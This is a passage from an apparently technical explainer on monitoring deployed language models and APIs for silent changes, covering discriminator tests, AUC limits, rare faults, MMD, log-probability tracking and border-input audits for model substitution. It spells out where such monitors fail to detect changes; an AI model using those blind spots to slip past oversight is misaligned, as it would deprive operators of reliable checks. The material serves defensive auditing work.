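*On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) explains a drawback of responding to the capacity theorem with a larger network. In the paper's terms, a class of discriminators is discriminative if its neural net distance is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and it generalises if the distance computed from samples is close to the true one. Adding networks to a class can increase the distance between two distributions but never reduce it. However, a larger class needs more data before the computed distance becomes reliable.

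Zhang and colleagues proved that even the class of all single neurons is discriminative for inputs in a bounded region. A single neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed non-linear function to the result. If every neuron has the same average under both distributions, then so does every sum of neurons, including every network with one hidden layer. These networks can approximate any continuous function, so every continuous function also has the same average under both distributions, which is possible only if the distributions are equal.

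This is compatible with the capacity theorem because a distance can be positive and still very small. Suppose each reply contains a case number from 0 to 999. Before an update, every even number is equally likely and no odd number appears. After it, every odd number is equally likely and no even number appears. The total variation distance is therefore 1. But if the discriminator is a single neuron that takes the case number and outputs a score between 0 and 1, its score can only rise or only fall as the number increases. Each odd number directly follows an even one, so the average scores before and after the update differ by at most 1/500. The best accuracy is 50.1%, and by the power formula, a test with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 and a power of 0.9 needs about 3.3 million held-out replies.

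A more flexible network could learn the label of each number separately. With 100 training replies, it would have seen about a tenth of the numbers, and its accuracy would be about 55%. With 1,000, it would reach 82%. If the operator supplied the last digit as a separate input, a very small discriminator could learn the difference from a handful of replies. What a discriminator can detect therefore depends on how its input is represented as well as on its number of parameters.

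An operator who doesn't know what kind of change to expect can train both a small and a large discriminator and split the allowed false-alarm rate between them.

### Why a low AUC does not certify closeness

Audits of generated data often use simple discriminators. Li and colleagues, whose simulated intensive-care records passed such an audit, proved a limit on what linear scores (weighted sums of features plus a constant) can show. For any linear score that uses at least one feature, and for any AUC from 0 to 1, there are two distributions with no outputs in common for which the score has exactly that AUC. An AUC of 0.5, the level expected from chance, therefore doesn't establish that generated data resembles real data.

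Suppose the approved assistant's replies are always 200 words long. After an update, they are 240 words long with probability 0.6 and 140 words long with probability 0.4, so the average is still 200 words. A discriminator that gives longer replies higher scores ranks a new reply above an old one 60% of the time, so its AUC is 0.6. Yet the total variation distance between the old and new length distributions is 1, because no length occurs both before and after the update.

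Training a linear discriminator on these replies would make the shift look even smaller. Li and colleagues used logistic regression, which converts a linear score into a probability, with a penalty on large weights. They proved that, with unlimited data, training sets every weight to zero exactly when all the features have the same averages in the two distributions. Every reply then gets the same score, so the AUC is one half. Adding the squared difference between a reply's length and 200 words as a feature would solve the problem here. This feature is 0 for every old reply and either 1,600 or 3,600 for every new one, so a linear score on it has an AUC of 1.

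The audit used four summaries of each of the 161 channels in a patient's record, for a total of 644 features. One of the summaries was the standard deviation, so the audit could detect a change in how much a measurement typically varied within a record. It could not detect a change in how the features varied together if their averages stayed the same. When Li and colleagues audited a related simulated dataset, the audit did not flag random noise of 0.15 standard deviations that they had added to the real records.

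Under strong assumptions, a low AUC can put an upper limit on the total variation distance. If both sets of features are Gaussian with the same covariance, the best possible score is linear, and an AUC of 0.75 for that score corresponds to a total variation distance of about 0.37. But the penalty can cause training to produce a different linear score, and then the limit no longer holds. Li and colleagues use the Gaussian model only for calibration and state that it does not describe their data.

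A reliable upper limit on the total variation distance would be very useful. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) points out that if this distance is at most τ, the result of any yes-or-no evaluation differs by at most τ between the two distributions. If τ were 0.02 and 3% of the approved system's replies were harmful, at most 5% of the current system's replies could be. The paper, which is about generated data that stand in for a real population, warns that establishing such a limit may require very large samples or assumptions about the structure of the data.

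Even a discriminator of unlimited capacity can need large samples. Suppose a system has 10¹² equally likely replies and a fault removes a random half of them. The total variation distance between the outputs before and after the fault is 0.5. But in a sample of 100,000 replies from before the fault and 100,000 from after it, the probability that any reply occurs twice is about 2.5%. Without a repeat, someone who does not know how the missing replies differ from the rest has no evidence of the fault.

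### Bounded distinguishers of language models

Language models learn to imitate text by predicting the next token, without competing against a discriminator. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves that this training can still produce a model whose text no discriminator below a certain size can reliably tell from real text. The paper's discriminators, called distinguishers, receive the beginning of a document and the next k tokens, and output 0 or 1. A distinguisher's advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 for the model's continuations and how often it does so for real ones, averaged over all positions in documents from the training distribution.

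The theorem concerns recurrent neural networks, which read text one token at a time and keep a working memory. It takes as given a largest acceptable advantage ε, a window of k tokens, and limits on the distinguisher's size and running time. Training minimises the next-token loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each actual next token. With probability at least 0.9, the procedure yields a model against which no permitted distinguisher has an advantage above ε. If the largest permitted distinguisher has size ℓ, the model's size is at most proportional to k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴, regardless of document length.

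The proof shows that any successful distinguisher can be used to improve the model. If a distinguisher that reads a window of k tokens has advantage α, then multiplying the probability of the continuations it flags by e^(−α), and rescaling, lowers the loss by at least α²/(4k) per token. A somewhat larger network can contain both the original model and this correction. Cao and Vempala therefore train models of two neighbouring sizes and compare their losses, without having to find a distinguisher. If the larger model's loss is not lower by at least ε²/(4k), the smaller one has no distinguisher with an advantage above ε. For an ε of 0.1 and a window of 10 tokens, this threshold is 0.00025 nats per token. The loss cannot keep falling by that amount indefinitely, so a size chosen at random from a large enough range usually passes the test.

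The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest loss that a network of the given size can achieve over the whole training distribution, which gradient descent on a finite sample does not guarantee. The bound on the model's running time also grows extremely fast. For the same ε and k, the model can take about 10⁴⁰¹⁰ times as many steps as the distinguisher, if the unspecified constant in the exponent is 1. The theorem is therefore better evidence about why next-token training works in principle than about any model in use.

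The theorem's conclusion is compatible with the tests by Desai and colleagues, in which a commercial detector caught 97% of AI-written documents. Companies fine-tune their chat models after next-token training, which deliberately moves the outputs away from the training text. The theorem compares continuations of the same beginnings, whereas a detector can also use any difference in how documents begin. It also covers only distinguishers much smaller than the model. For an ε of 0.1 and a window of 10 tokens, the formula makes the model about a million times larger than the distinguisher, ignoring constants.

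Detectors can also combine many weak signals. Suppose a distinguisher outputs 1 for 50% of human windows and 55% of a model's windows, an advantage of 0.05, and that its outputs are independent across windows. Over 1,000 windows, it outputs 1 about 500 times for human text and 550 times for the model's text, with a standard deviation of about 16. A cut-off at 525 classifies 94% of documents of this length correctly. If each window is 10 tokens long, the document must be 10,000 tokens long. For a document of 1,000 tokens, accuracy falls to 69%.

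The theorem matters most for monitoring when a provider replaces an approved model with one trained to imitate its outputs, as in distillation. The approved model's replies are then the new model's training distribution, and a small discriminator with a short window might detect little difference between the two models even if longer passages had become less coherent. An operator who suspects such a replacement should use a discriminator that takes whole replies as input.

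Cao and Vempala also observe that checking an answer can take far less computation than producing it. A model asked for the prime factors of a large number has to factor it, whereas a distinguisher only has to multiply the proposed factors and check that they are prime. An operator can run the code in a reply, or recalculate its arithmetic, and give the result to the discriminator as an extra feature. A discriminator given only the text might not detect an increase in wrong answers.

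### Rare changes

Some changes barely affect accuracy even if the discriminator is ideal. Suppose a fault alters a share δ of the outputs and leaves the rest as they were. If r is the distribution of the altered outputs, the current distribution is (1 − δ)p + δr, and its total variation distance from p is δ times the distance between r and p. It therefore cannot exceed δ, so

best accuracy ≤ ½ + δ/2.

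If a fault affects one reply in a thousand, accuracy is limited to 50.05%. An accuracy test with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 and a power of 0.9 needs about 13 million held-out outputs, even though a sample of 3,000 current replies has a 0.95 probability of containing at least one altered reply (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). The test needs so many more because accuracy weights the classification of an altered reply the same as each of the thousands of guesses about unaffected replies.

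A statistic that considers only extreme cases can need far fewer replies. Suppose the altered replies have a recognisable feature that never occurs in approved ones. If the two samples are the same size, seven replies with the feature are enough for an alarm when all seven come from the current version, because the probability of this by chance is 0.5⁷, or 0.008. About 10,500 replies from each version will include at least seven altered ones with probability 0.9, which makes 21,000 replies in total instead of 13 million. Sometimes a single reply is enough, for example if it reveals another customer's password.

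Detection depends on how recognisable the altered replies are. If one reply in 1,000 is altered and the distance between altered and ordinary replies is only 0.2, the overall distance is 0.0002, and an accuracy test needs about 325 million outputs. Counting extreme cases doesn't help much either, because no single reply stands out enough. The discriminator also has to learn the feature from very few examples. Among 10,000 current training replies, only about 10 are altered, and the other 9,990 are labelled "current" but are no different from the reference sample. A rule written for a known fault avoids this problem.

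Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025, which describes three infrastructure faults, shows how much the share of affected traffic matters. If every misrouted reply were perfectly recognisable, these would be the sample sizes for the routing error in its worst hour (16%), in its early phase (0.8%) and at its peak on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that also offers Claude (0.18%):

| Share of requests affected | Held-out replies for an accuracy test | Current replies for a 95% chance of including a faulty one |
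|---|---|---|
| 16% | about 500 | 18 |
| 0.8% | about 203,000 | 373 |
| 0.18% | about 4 million | 1,663 |

A customer who collected 1,000 current replies a day would need more than three months to detect the early phase of the error with an accuracy test. In practice, a reply from a misconfigured server may look ordinary, which would make the numbers in the second column much larger.

The second fault sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. Counting characters from unexpected scripts in a modest sample could have revealed it without a trained discriminator. The third fault, a compiler bug, occasionally disrupted the selection of the most probable tokens. It would probably have been harder to recognise, because a less probable word can still fit the sentence.

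Dividing the traffic into groups can make a rare fault common within one of them. Suppose an operator has 125 groups of servers with equal traffic, and one group, which handles 0.8% of requests, is faulty. If the distance between faulty and ordinary replies is 0.2, the distance over all traffic is 0.0016, and an accuracy test needs about 5 million held-out replies. Within the faulty group, the distance is still 0.2. Testing each group separately, at a false-alarm rate of 0.01/125, takes about 630 held-out replies per group, or 79,000 in total, provided the discriminator reaches the best accuracy in the faulty group. Anthropic reported that a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have follow-up requests sent there too, so a customer who cannot see which server produced a reply could group replies by conversation instead.

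## Finding what changed and whether it matters

After an alarm, the operator has to find out what changed and whether it does any harm.

### Confirming and locating the change

The operator should first repeat the test on outputs that did not contribute to the alarm. If nothing has changed and each test has a false-alarm rate of 1%, two independent tests will both raise an alarm only once in 10,000 times. The discriminator that raised the alarm can score the new outputs without retraining. The reference outputs should also be new, because chance peculiarities in the old ones would affect both tests. At least some of the current outputs should come from the period of the alarm, since a temporary fault may have ended before the second test.

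A difference that recurs may still come from how the operator collects the data. A new logging tool that cuts off replies at 2,000 characters, or replaces curly quotation marks with straight ones, gives the discriminator an easy cue. The operator can check for this by sending the same stored replies through the old and new tools and comparing the results character by character. Fixed or paired prompts rule out a change in the mix of requests.

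Averaging the discriminator's scores by hour, server and language often shows where to look next. If the average drops at a release, or on only one group of servers, that release or group is the obvious thing to check first. The operator can then read the outputs with the most extreme scores, alongside some chosen at random for comparison. Rabanser and colleagues found that discriminators tended to help describe shifts and judge whether they were harmful.

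Grouping the extreme outputs by topic, kind of request or embedding similarity lets an operator count them rather than rely on impressions. If the operator checks 50 groups, a few will probably differ by chance, so any group that stands out needs a second count on new data.

The last step is to retrain the discriminator without the suspected cue. Suppose a discriminator reaches 62% accuracy and the current replies are noticeably longer than the reference replies. The operator can pair each current reply with a reference reply of similar length and retrain on the pairs. If accuracy falls to 50%, length probably explains the difference, but if it stays at 57%, something else has changed too. Removing one cue often leaves others. When Sun and colleagues used instructions in the prompt to control the length and format of replies, their classifier still identified which model wrote each reply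 with high accuracy.

A superficial cue may nevertheless matter to users. If a new instruction makes replies too short to be useful, length is the fault itself.

### Turning scores into weights

The density ratio from a calibrated score C can serve as a weight for each output:

w = C/(1 − C).

The current system produces outputs with large weights much less often than the reference does, and outputs with weights near zero much more often. Small errors in extreme scores can change the weights a lot. A score of 0.99 gives a weight of 99, while 0.999 gives 999.

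Suppose the support assistant's operator has grouped its replies more finely after the rise in refusals:

| Kind of reply | Reference share | Current share | Score C | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with a link to the returns form | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| Other answer | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 1.18 |
| Question | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Refusal of a refund | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
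| Other refusal | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 1.06 |

About 120 of the 1,000 current replies refuse a refund, so anyone who reads the current replies with the smallest weights will quickly notice the refusals. The missing links to the returns form are harder to notice in the current sample, because the 10 replies that still contain one look normal. The operator has to look for large weights in the reference sample, where 40 replies per 1,000 contain the link. Together, the two tails suggest that the assistant now refuses some customers whom it used to send to the returns form.

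The operator can also use the weights to check the discriminator. Counting each current reply w times should reproduce the reference shares. Refusals then make up 0.12 × 0.083 + 0.18 × 1.056, or 0.20, as they did before the change. Reweighting cannot restore a kind of reply that has disappeared, because the current sample has none to count.

### Weights in particle physics

Physicists use generative models as fast substitutes for slow simulations, so they have a reliable reference sample and need to know exactly where a model goes wrong. In *How to Understand Limitations of Generative Networks*, Das, Favaro and colleagues (2023) applied classifier weights to three such tasks.

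The first used simulated jets, which are narrow sprays of particles. The researchers distorted the distribution of jet mass by removing the heaviest jets, blurring the distribution, or shifting it slightly. They trained classifiers on 100,000 distorted and 100,000 original jets and combined 25 of them to get stable scores. When the heaviest jets were missing, the AUC was close to 0.5, but the weights had a long upper tail that consisted only of original jets. The jets in that tail were heavy, which showed what kind of jet was missing from the distorted set.

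The AUC is insensitive here because it averages over all outputs. If a system loses 1% of its former outputs and the rest keep their relative frequencies, even an ideal discriminator has an AUC of only 0.505. It assigns infinite weight to the lost outputs and a weight of 0.99 to all others.

The second task was to generate particle showers in a calorimeter, a detector that absorbs particles and records their energy. For photons, the weights revealed three faults. The generator produced too few faint showers that left no energy in the last of three layers, and too many that left energy in only one cell of that layer. Das and colleagues attribute both faults to noise added during training, which can push a faint cell just above or below the detection threshold. The generator also produced too few showers that began late and left little energy in the first layer. For pions, whose showers are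 more complex, the weights showed that corrections were needed almost everywhere, which made individual faults harder to identify.

The third task was to generate collisions that produce a Z boson and one to three jets. An older generator made the peak in the Z boson's mass distribution too wide. Weights reached about 1.5 at the peak and fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 on either side. A newer version largely fixed the peak, but it put some jets closer together than the simulation allows. Among events with two or three jets, at least 95% of those with a weight below 0.06 had this fault. The newer version also missed a concentration of jets at slightly larger separations, which reweighting the generated events restored. The researchers then searched other quantities and found errors in the mass of the third jet, which physicists do not usually check for this kind of generator. Reweighting corrected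 those errors too.

The weights showed where these errors were but not what caused them, so Das and colleagues trained a version of the generator that estimates its own uncertainty. The estimated uncertainty was large enough to cover the error in the third jet's mass, which suggests too little training data. It did not cover the missing concentration of jets, so that fault probably comes from the network's design.

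A wide spread of weights can also be an artefact of overfitting. When a classifier was deliberately overfitted to two samples from the same simulation, its AUC on test data stayed at 0.5, but its weights spread further from 1 as training continued. A calibration check on held-out outputs reveals the overfitting.

*Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka, 2026), a review of such methods in physics, argues that validation should measure the size and location of discrepancies instead of asking whether any exist, because large enough samples always reveal some. It recommends combining checks based on knowledge of the subject, overall measures of distance, and classifier tests. It also recommends using the classifier to reweight the generated sample, then comparing the result with the reference sample, one quantity at a time. A visible mismatch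 shows that the classifier is unreliable, but a good match does not prove that it has learned everything.

Simple checks are still necessary. In *CaloDREAM*, Favaro, Ore and colleagues (2024) found that one of their generators for calorimeter simulation produced too many cells with very low energy. Ordinary histograms showed the fault clearly, but their classifier did not detect it.

Physicists can plot weights against mass, energy or angle, but text has no ready-made axes. Diefenbacher and colleagues add that accuracy is difficult even to define for language, because there is no fundamental theory of text. The operator of a language model has to choose which quantities to plot the weights against, such as the topic of the request or the decision and facts in the reply.

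### Why a shift need not be harmful

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) argues that tests for shift do not measure how well a model performs, so they can raise an alarm when performance has not declined. The paper concerns prediction models, but the objection applies equally to generative ones.

The weights make the relationship precise. Let h(x) be 1 if an output x is bad and 0 if it is acceptable, where x includes the prompt. The average of h over the reference distribution p equals the average of w(x)h(x) over the current distribution q. Since the weights average 1 over q, the change in the rate of bad outputs is

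E_q[h] − E_p[h] = −Cov_q(w, h),

where Cov_q is the covariance over current outputs. A shift therefore makes the outputs worse on average only if bad outputs tend to have low weights.

If an update removes the word "Certainly" from the start of half of all replies, a discriminator can tell old replies from new ones with 75% accuracy. But if nothing else changes, the replies are as useful as before. With the support assistant, the same weights can occur whether the error rate rises or stays the same. If 60% of the refund refusals are wrong, compared with 2% of all other replies, the overall error rate has risen from 2.6% to 9.0%. If there are more refusals because more customers now ask for refunds they are not entitled to, and only 2% of the refusals are wrong, the overall error rate stays at 2%.

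### Version updates that make some answers worse

An update can improve a model on average and still make many of its answers worse. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for a signal that would identify those answers. They compared old and new versions of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on six benchmarks. Their main analysis covers five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families.

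A negative flip is a question that the old version of a model answered correctly and the new version gets wrong. On MATH, a set of competition problems, version 0.3 of Mistral scored 1.8 percentage points higher than version 0.2, but it failed 248 of the 449 problems that the older version had solved. Each version answered each question only once, so some flips may reflect unstable answers rather than a lasting loss of ability.

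The simplest signal was the new model's confidence in its own answer. Sheng and Lu then tested whether other signals added anything to it. One of them, likelihood drift, is closely related to a discriminator's weights. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old models' probabilities for the new answer, divided by the number of tokens, so it equals −ln w per token for a given prompt. The ranges below cover the five updates, and the AUC measures how well a signal ranks flips above other questions that the old model had answered correctly:

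| Benchmark | Correct answers lost | AUC of new model's confidence | Change in AUC from adding likelihood drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 25–29% | 0.82 to 0.85 | not measured |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | 29–47% | 0.65 to 0.74 | not measured |
| GSM8K (simpler mathematics) | 3–24% | 0.62 to 0.78 | −0.065 to +0.037 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 5–55% | 0.57 to 0.68 | −0.007 to +0.079 |
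| HumanEval (code) | 10–25% | 0.42 to 0.80 | −0.112 to +0.215 |
| MBPP (code) | 10–14% | 0.62 to 0.79 | −0.023 to +0.103 |

Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while signals that compare the two versions helped more often with code and harder mathematics. No signal was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely improved on the best single signal. The HumanEval results are particularly uncertain because each update produced only 10 to 17 flips.

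The multiple-choice results also show that a measure of change differs from a measure of harm. On MMLU-Pro, the JSD between the two models' probabilities for the answer options ranked flips almost perfectly (AUC 0.94 to 1.00) on questions that the old model had answered correctly, where any change of answer is a change for the worse. On all questions, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.77, because the JSD is also high when a wrong answer becomes right. An operator in deployment usually does not know which old answers were correct.

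Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In the three cases they report in detail, signals that compare versions caught 27% to 31% of the flips. Accuracy changed by only −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 percentage points, because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so an operator would probably do somewhat worse.

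### The Detectron

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces the Detectron, a test for shifts likely to harm a particular classifier. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs while the correct label for each input stays the same. The Detectron checks whether the classifier's training data still determine how it should label the new inputs.

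One method trains further classifiers of the same type to fit the original labelled data but disagree with the deployed classifier on the new, unlabelled inputs. Each of the m new inputs counts 1/(m + 1) as much as a training example, so disagreeing on all of them counts for less than getting one more training example right. If the new classifiers can still easily disagree with the deployed one, the training data don't determine the correct labels for these inputs, and the deployed classifier's predictions are hard to trust.

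Some disagreement is possible even on familiar inputs. The Detectron therefore repeats the procedure, typically 100 times, on unseen samples from the original distribution. It raises an alarm if disagreement on the new inputs exceeds the 95th percentile of these results. A second version compares how uncertain the combined predictions are. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, this version detected real shifts much more often than a classifier two-sample test in most cases:

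| Data | New inputs | Detectron | Classifier two-sample test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (a newly collected set of everyday images) | 10 | 35% | 3% |
| | 50 | 92% | 4% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides from other hospitals) | 10 | 97% | 11% |
| | 50 | 100% | 59% |
| UCI Heart Disease (patient records) | 10 | 45% | 15% |
| | 50 | 100% | 98% |

All three shifts substantially reduced the deployed classifier's performance, so the results show that the Detectron can find harmful shifts in small samples, but not how often it ignores harmless ones. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), which also aims to flag only harmful changes, objects that comparing ensembles this way can require fine-tuning a large network and keeping the training data available after deployment.

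Ginsberg and colleagues suggest extending the method to models that predict numbers, but adapting it to text would require larger changes. Two replies can differ in every word and both be correct, so the operator would need a reliable way to tell whether they disagree in substance. The operator would also have to fine-tune several copies of the language model that stay good on familiar prompts but give different answers to new ones, which a customer with only API access usually cannot do. Even then, the test would address unfamiliar prompts, but a monitor also has to detect changes in the model itself.

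The Detectron would be easier to apply to an automated grader that labels replies as acceptable or harmful, because such a grader is an ordinary classifier with labelled training data. After an alarm, the test could indicate whether the grader's labels are still trustworthy for the new replies.

### Deciding what to do

To decide whether to keep a changed system, the operator needs a direct measure of quality and safety, with a limit chosen before the results are known. People or a validated grader should judge random samples from both periods without knowing which period each reply came from. Replies with extreme discriminator scores are useful for finding faults, but judging only those would exaggerate how often faults occur. In the support example, 60% of the refund refusals were wrong, but only 9% of all current replies were.

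Suppose the operator will accept an increase of at most 2 percentage points in the error rate. Graders find 10 errors in 400 reference replies and 36 in 400 current ones. The increase is 6.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.3 to 9.7, so the operator should reject the change. If graders had instead found 3 errors in 100 reference replies and 9 in 100 current ones, the interval would run from about −0.5 to 12.5 points, which is too wide for a decision.

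| Result of the investigation | Action |
|---|---|
| The difference does not recur in other outputs from the same period | Record the alarm and continue monitoring |
| The logging changed | Repair the logging and repeat the comparison |
| Only the mix of requests changed | Check quality and safety on the new mix |
| The system changed, and the whole interval is below the limit | Accept the change and renew the reference sample |
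| The system changed, and the interval contains the limit | Grade more replies, and keep the old version for high-risk requests if it does better on them |
| The system changed, and the whole interval is above the limit | Restore the old version or repair the new one |

A single severe failure, such as a leaked password, justifies immediate action whatever the interval. The operator should also grade samples and run safety tests on a regular schedule, even without an alarm, because a rise in dangerous advice from 0.1% to 0.3% of replies would barely affect a discriminator's accuracy.

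## When another test does better than a trained discriminator

A discriminator has to learn a difference before it can test for it. For the support assistant whose refusals rose by half, training and testing together took about 2,600 replies. An operator who can choose the prompts, see the model's token probabilities or run a trusted copy can often use a test that detects a change with far fewer outputs, although most such tests reveal less about what changed.

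### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two samples without training a classifier. It needs a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two outputs are. Let y and y′ be independent reference outputs, and z and z′ independent current ones. Then

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)].

The result is above zero when outputs from the same sample are, on average, more similar than outputs from different samples. (Some authors use MMD for the square root of this quantity.)

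Suppose k is 1 when two of the support assistant's replies are of the same kind and 0 otherwise. Two old replies match with probability 0.38, two new ones with probability 0.34, and an old and a new one with probability 0.35. The MMD is therefore 0.38 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.02. With 1,000 replies from each period, the test can average k across all one million pairs of old and new replies.

The kernel determines which changes the test can detect. A kernel that counts only identical texts can detect any change in principle, but long replies are rarely identical, so it usually has nothing to count. Gao and colleagues use a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where two completions have the same token. They apply it only to completions of the same prompt, so the test needs several completions per prompt. These can be sampled from a fixed list of prompts, but logs of live traffic usually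 don't contain them.

The MMD with a Hamming kernel depends only on how often each token occurs at each position. Suppose a claims assistant used to answer one prompt with "refund approved" or "claim denied", equally often, and now answers "refund denied" or "claim approved", also equally often. If each word is one token, each word is as common in its position as before, so the MMD is zero. But no reply appears in both the old and new sets, so a discriminator that considers pairs of words could separate them perfectly.

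For most of their experiments, Gao and colleagues took short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages and asked models to continue them for up to 50 tokens. Each test used 25 prompts and 250 completions from each system, an average of ten per prompt, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Its median power against quantization and watermarking (adding a hidden statistical pattern that identifies generated text) was 77.4%, but the results varied widely between models:

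| Model | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 72% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 54% |

Commercial APIs often return text without marking where each token begins, so the researchers compared characters instead of tokens for those APIs. This reduced the test's power to detect the 4-bit version of Llama 3 8B from 93% to 38%, but using 50 completions per prompt raised it to about 100%. When one model was replaced with another from a different family, the test detected the change in every trial, even with ten completions per prompt.

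The 31 commercial endpoints belonged to nine providers. Because a provider could reasonably use either full or half precision, an endpoint failed only if its outputs differed from those of both versions of Meta's weights. Amazon Bedrock and Perplexity accounted for eight of the 11 failures. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded that company.

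On a set of coding problems, a larger MMD between two endpoints tended to go with a larger difference in accuracy (R² = 0.39), but it didn't predict which endpoint would do better.

### Weak results on small quantized models

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same method could catch a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. On smaller models with quantized weights, its power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, the false-alarm rate. This is far below Gao and colleagues' median, but it agrees with their results for the 8-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. An operator should therefore measure the test's power on the model in question before relying on it.

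For two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, the test worked well when every completion came from the 8-bit version. When only 20% did, its power fell to about 5%, because replacing only a share δ of the outputs multiplies the MMD by δ². A 20% share therefore leaves 4% of the original MMD.

Cai and colleagues also warn that the MMD can be large between two installations of the same model, even at a reputable provider such as Together AI. They cite Gao and colleagues for this, but Together AI passed every test in that audit. In Cai and colleagues' own comparison across 100 prompts, the outputs of several APIs never exactly matched local outputs, even when each system always chose the most probable token. However, an exact match is a much stricter requirement than a similar distribution. Gao and colleagues found large distances between some providers of the same model, but neither group can tell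 how much of that came from harmless software differences.

### Log-probability tracking

Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text, so a single reply contains information that would otherwise take many samples to estimate. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses this to monitor a model by sending it the single letter "x" and requesting one token.

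The log probabilities vary slightly even when the model has not changed, because other users' requests and differences between processors affect the arithmetic. The method therefore repeats the request, averages each token's log probability within each sample, and takes the mean absolute difference between the two samples' averages. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the method assigns it the lowest log probability in that list. A permutation test then gives a p-value.

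To compare methods, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five open-weight models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding noise. The AUC in the next table is the probability that a test on an altered model gives a higher statistic than a test on an unaltered one, and the costs are for hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices:

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
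| Benchmark of 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| MMD with the Hamming kernel | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for the first two AUCs overlap, so the clearest advantage over the benchmark is lower cost. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods had difficulty detecting low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which changes the weights much less.

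Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. For each endpoint, they compared the latest 24 replies with the previous 24, and kept a running mean and standard deviation of the statistic over 100 comparisons. The monitor raised an alarm only when the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean and above 1.0. A value of 1.0 means the listed tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The live monitor was therefore much less sensitive than the benchmark results suggest. Because it compared consecutive days, it was also likely to miss gradual drift.

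The monitor flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models. No provider confirmed a specific change. In June and July 2025, the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The recorded probabilities jumped enough to be convincing evidence that something changed, but the causes are unknown. In one case, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer.

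The main obstacle is access to log probabilities. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned them. A monitor that checks one token can also miss a change that appears only later in a reply, such as a tendency to stop sooner.

### Border inputs

In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues published a similarly cheap method for APIs that return only text. It relies on border inputs, prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first output token.

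A small change in the model can break a tie between two tokens, and a low temperature magnifies the effect. Suppose the tokens have equal logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities), and an update raises one logit by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.5025, which would take a huge sample to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, its odds become e¹⁰ to 1, so its probability exceeds 0.9999. Prompts with one clear favourite become useless at low temperatures, because the model gives the same token before and after a small update.

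Ties would almost never occur in exact arithmetic, but rounding and small variations between runs make them fairly common. The researchers found border inputs by sending random short prompts three times each and keeping those that produced more than one answer. With up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one on 76% of 131 commercial endpoints without paying for extra reasoning tokens.

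The operator first records 50 replies to each of five border inputs. Each later test collects three new replies per input, 15 in total, and averages the total variation distances between the old and new replies across the inputs. Several inputs are necessary because, when two replies are equally likely, three samples all match a quarter of the time even if the model hasn't changed. On altered open-weight models, this test reached an AUC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year with hourly testing. The best version of the MMD test reached 0.61 at a similar cost, and reaching 0.88 cost $67 a year.

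Daily tests of 53 commercial endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model. Two others may be related to a DeepSeek update in the same changelog, although they occurred at other providers. The method is harder to use on models that reason before they answer. Each test may cost more, and two endpoints hid the reasoning, so the researchers could not see the first token.

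### Simple choices for auditing a relay

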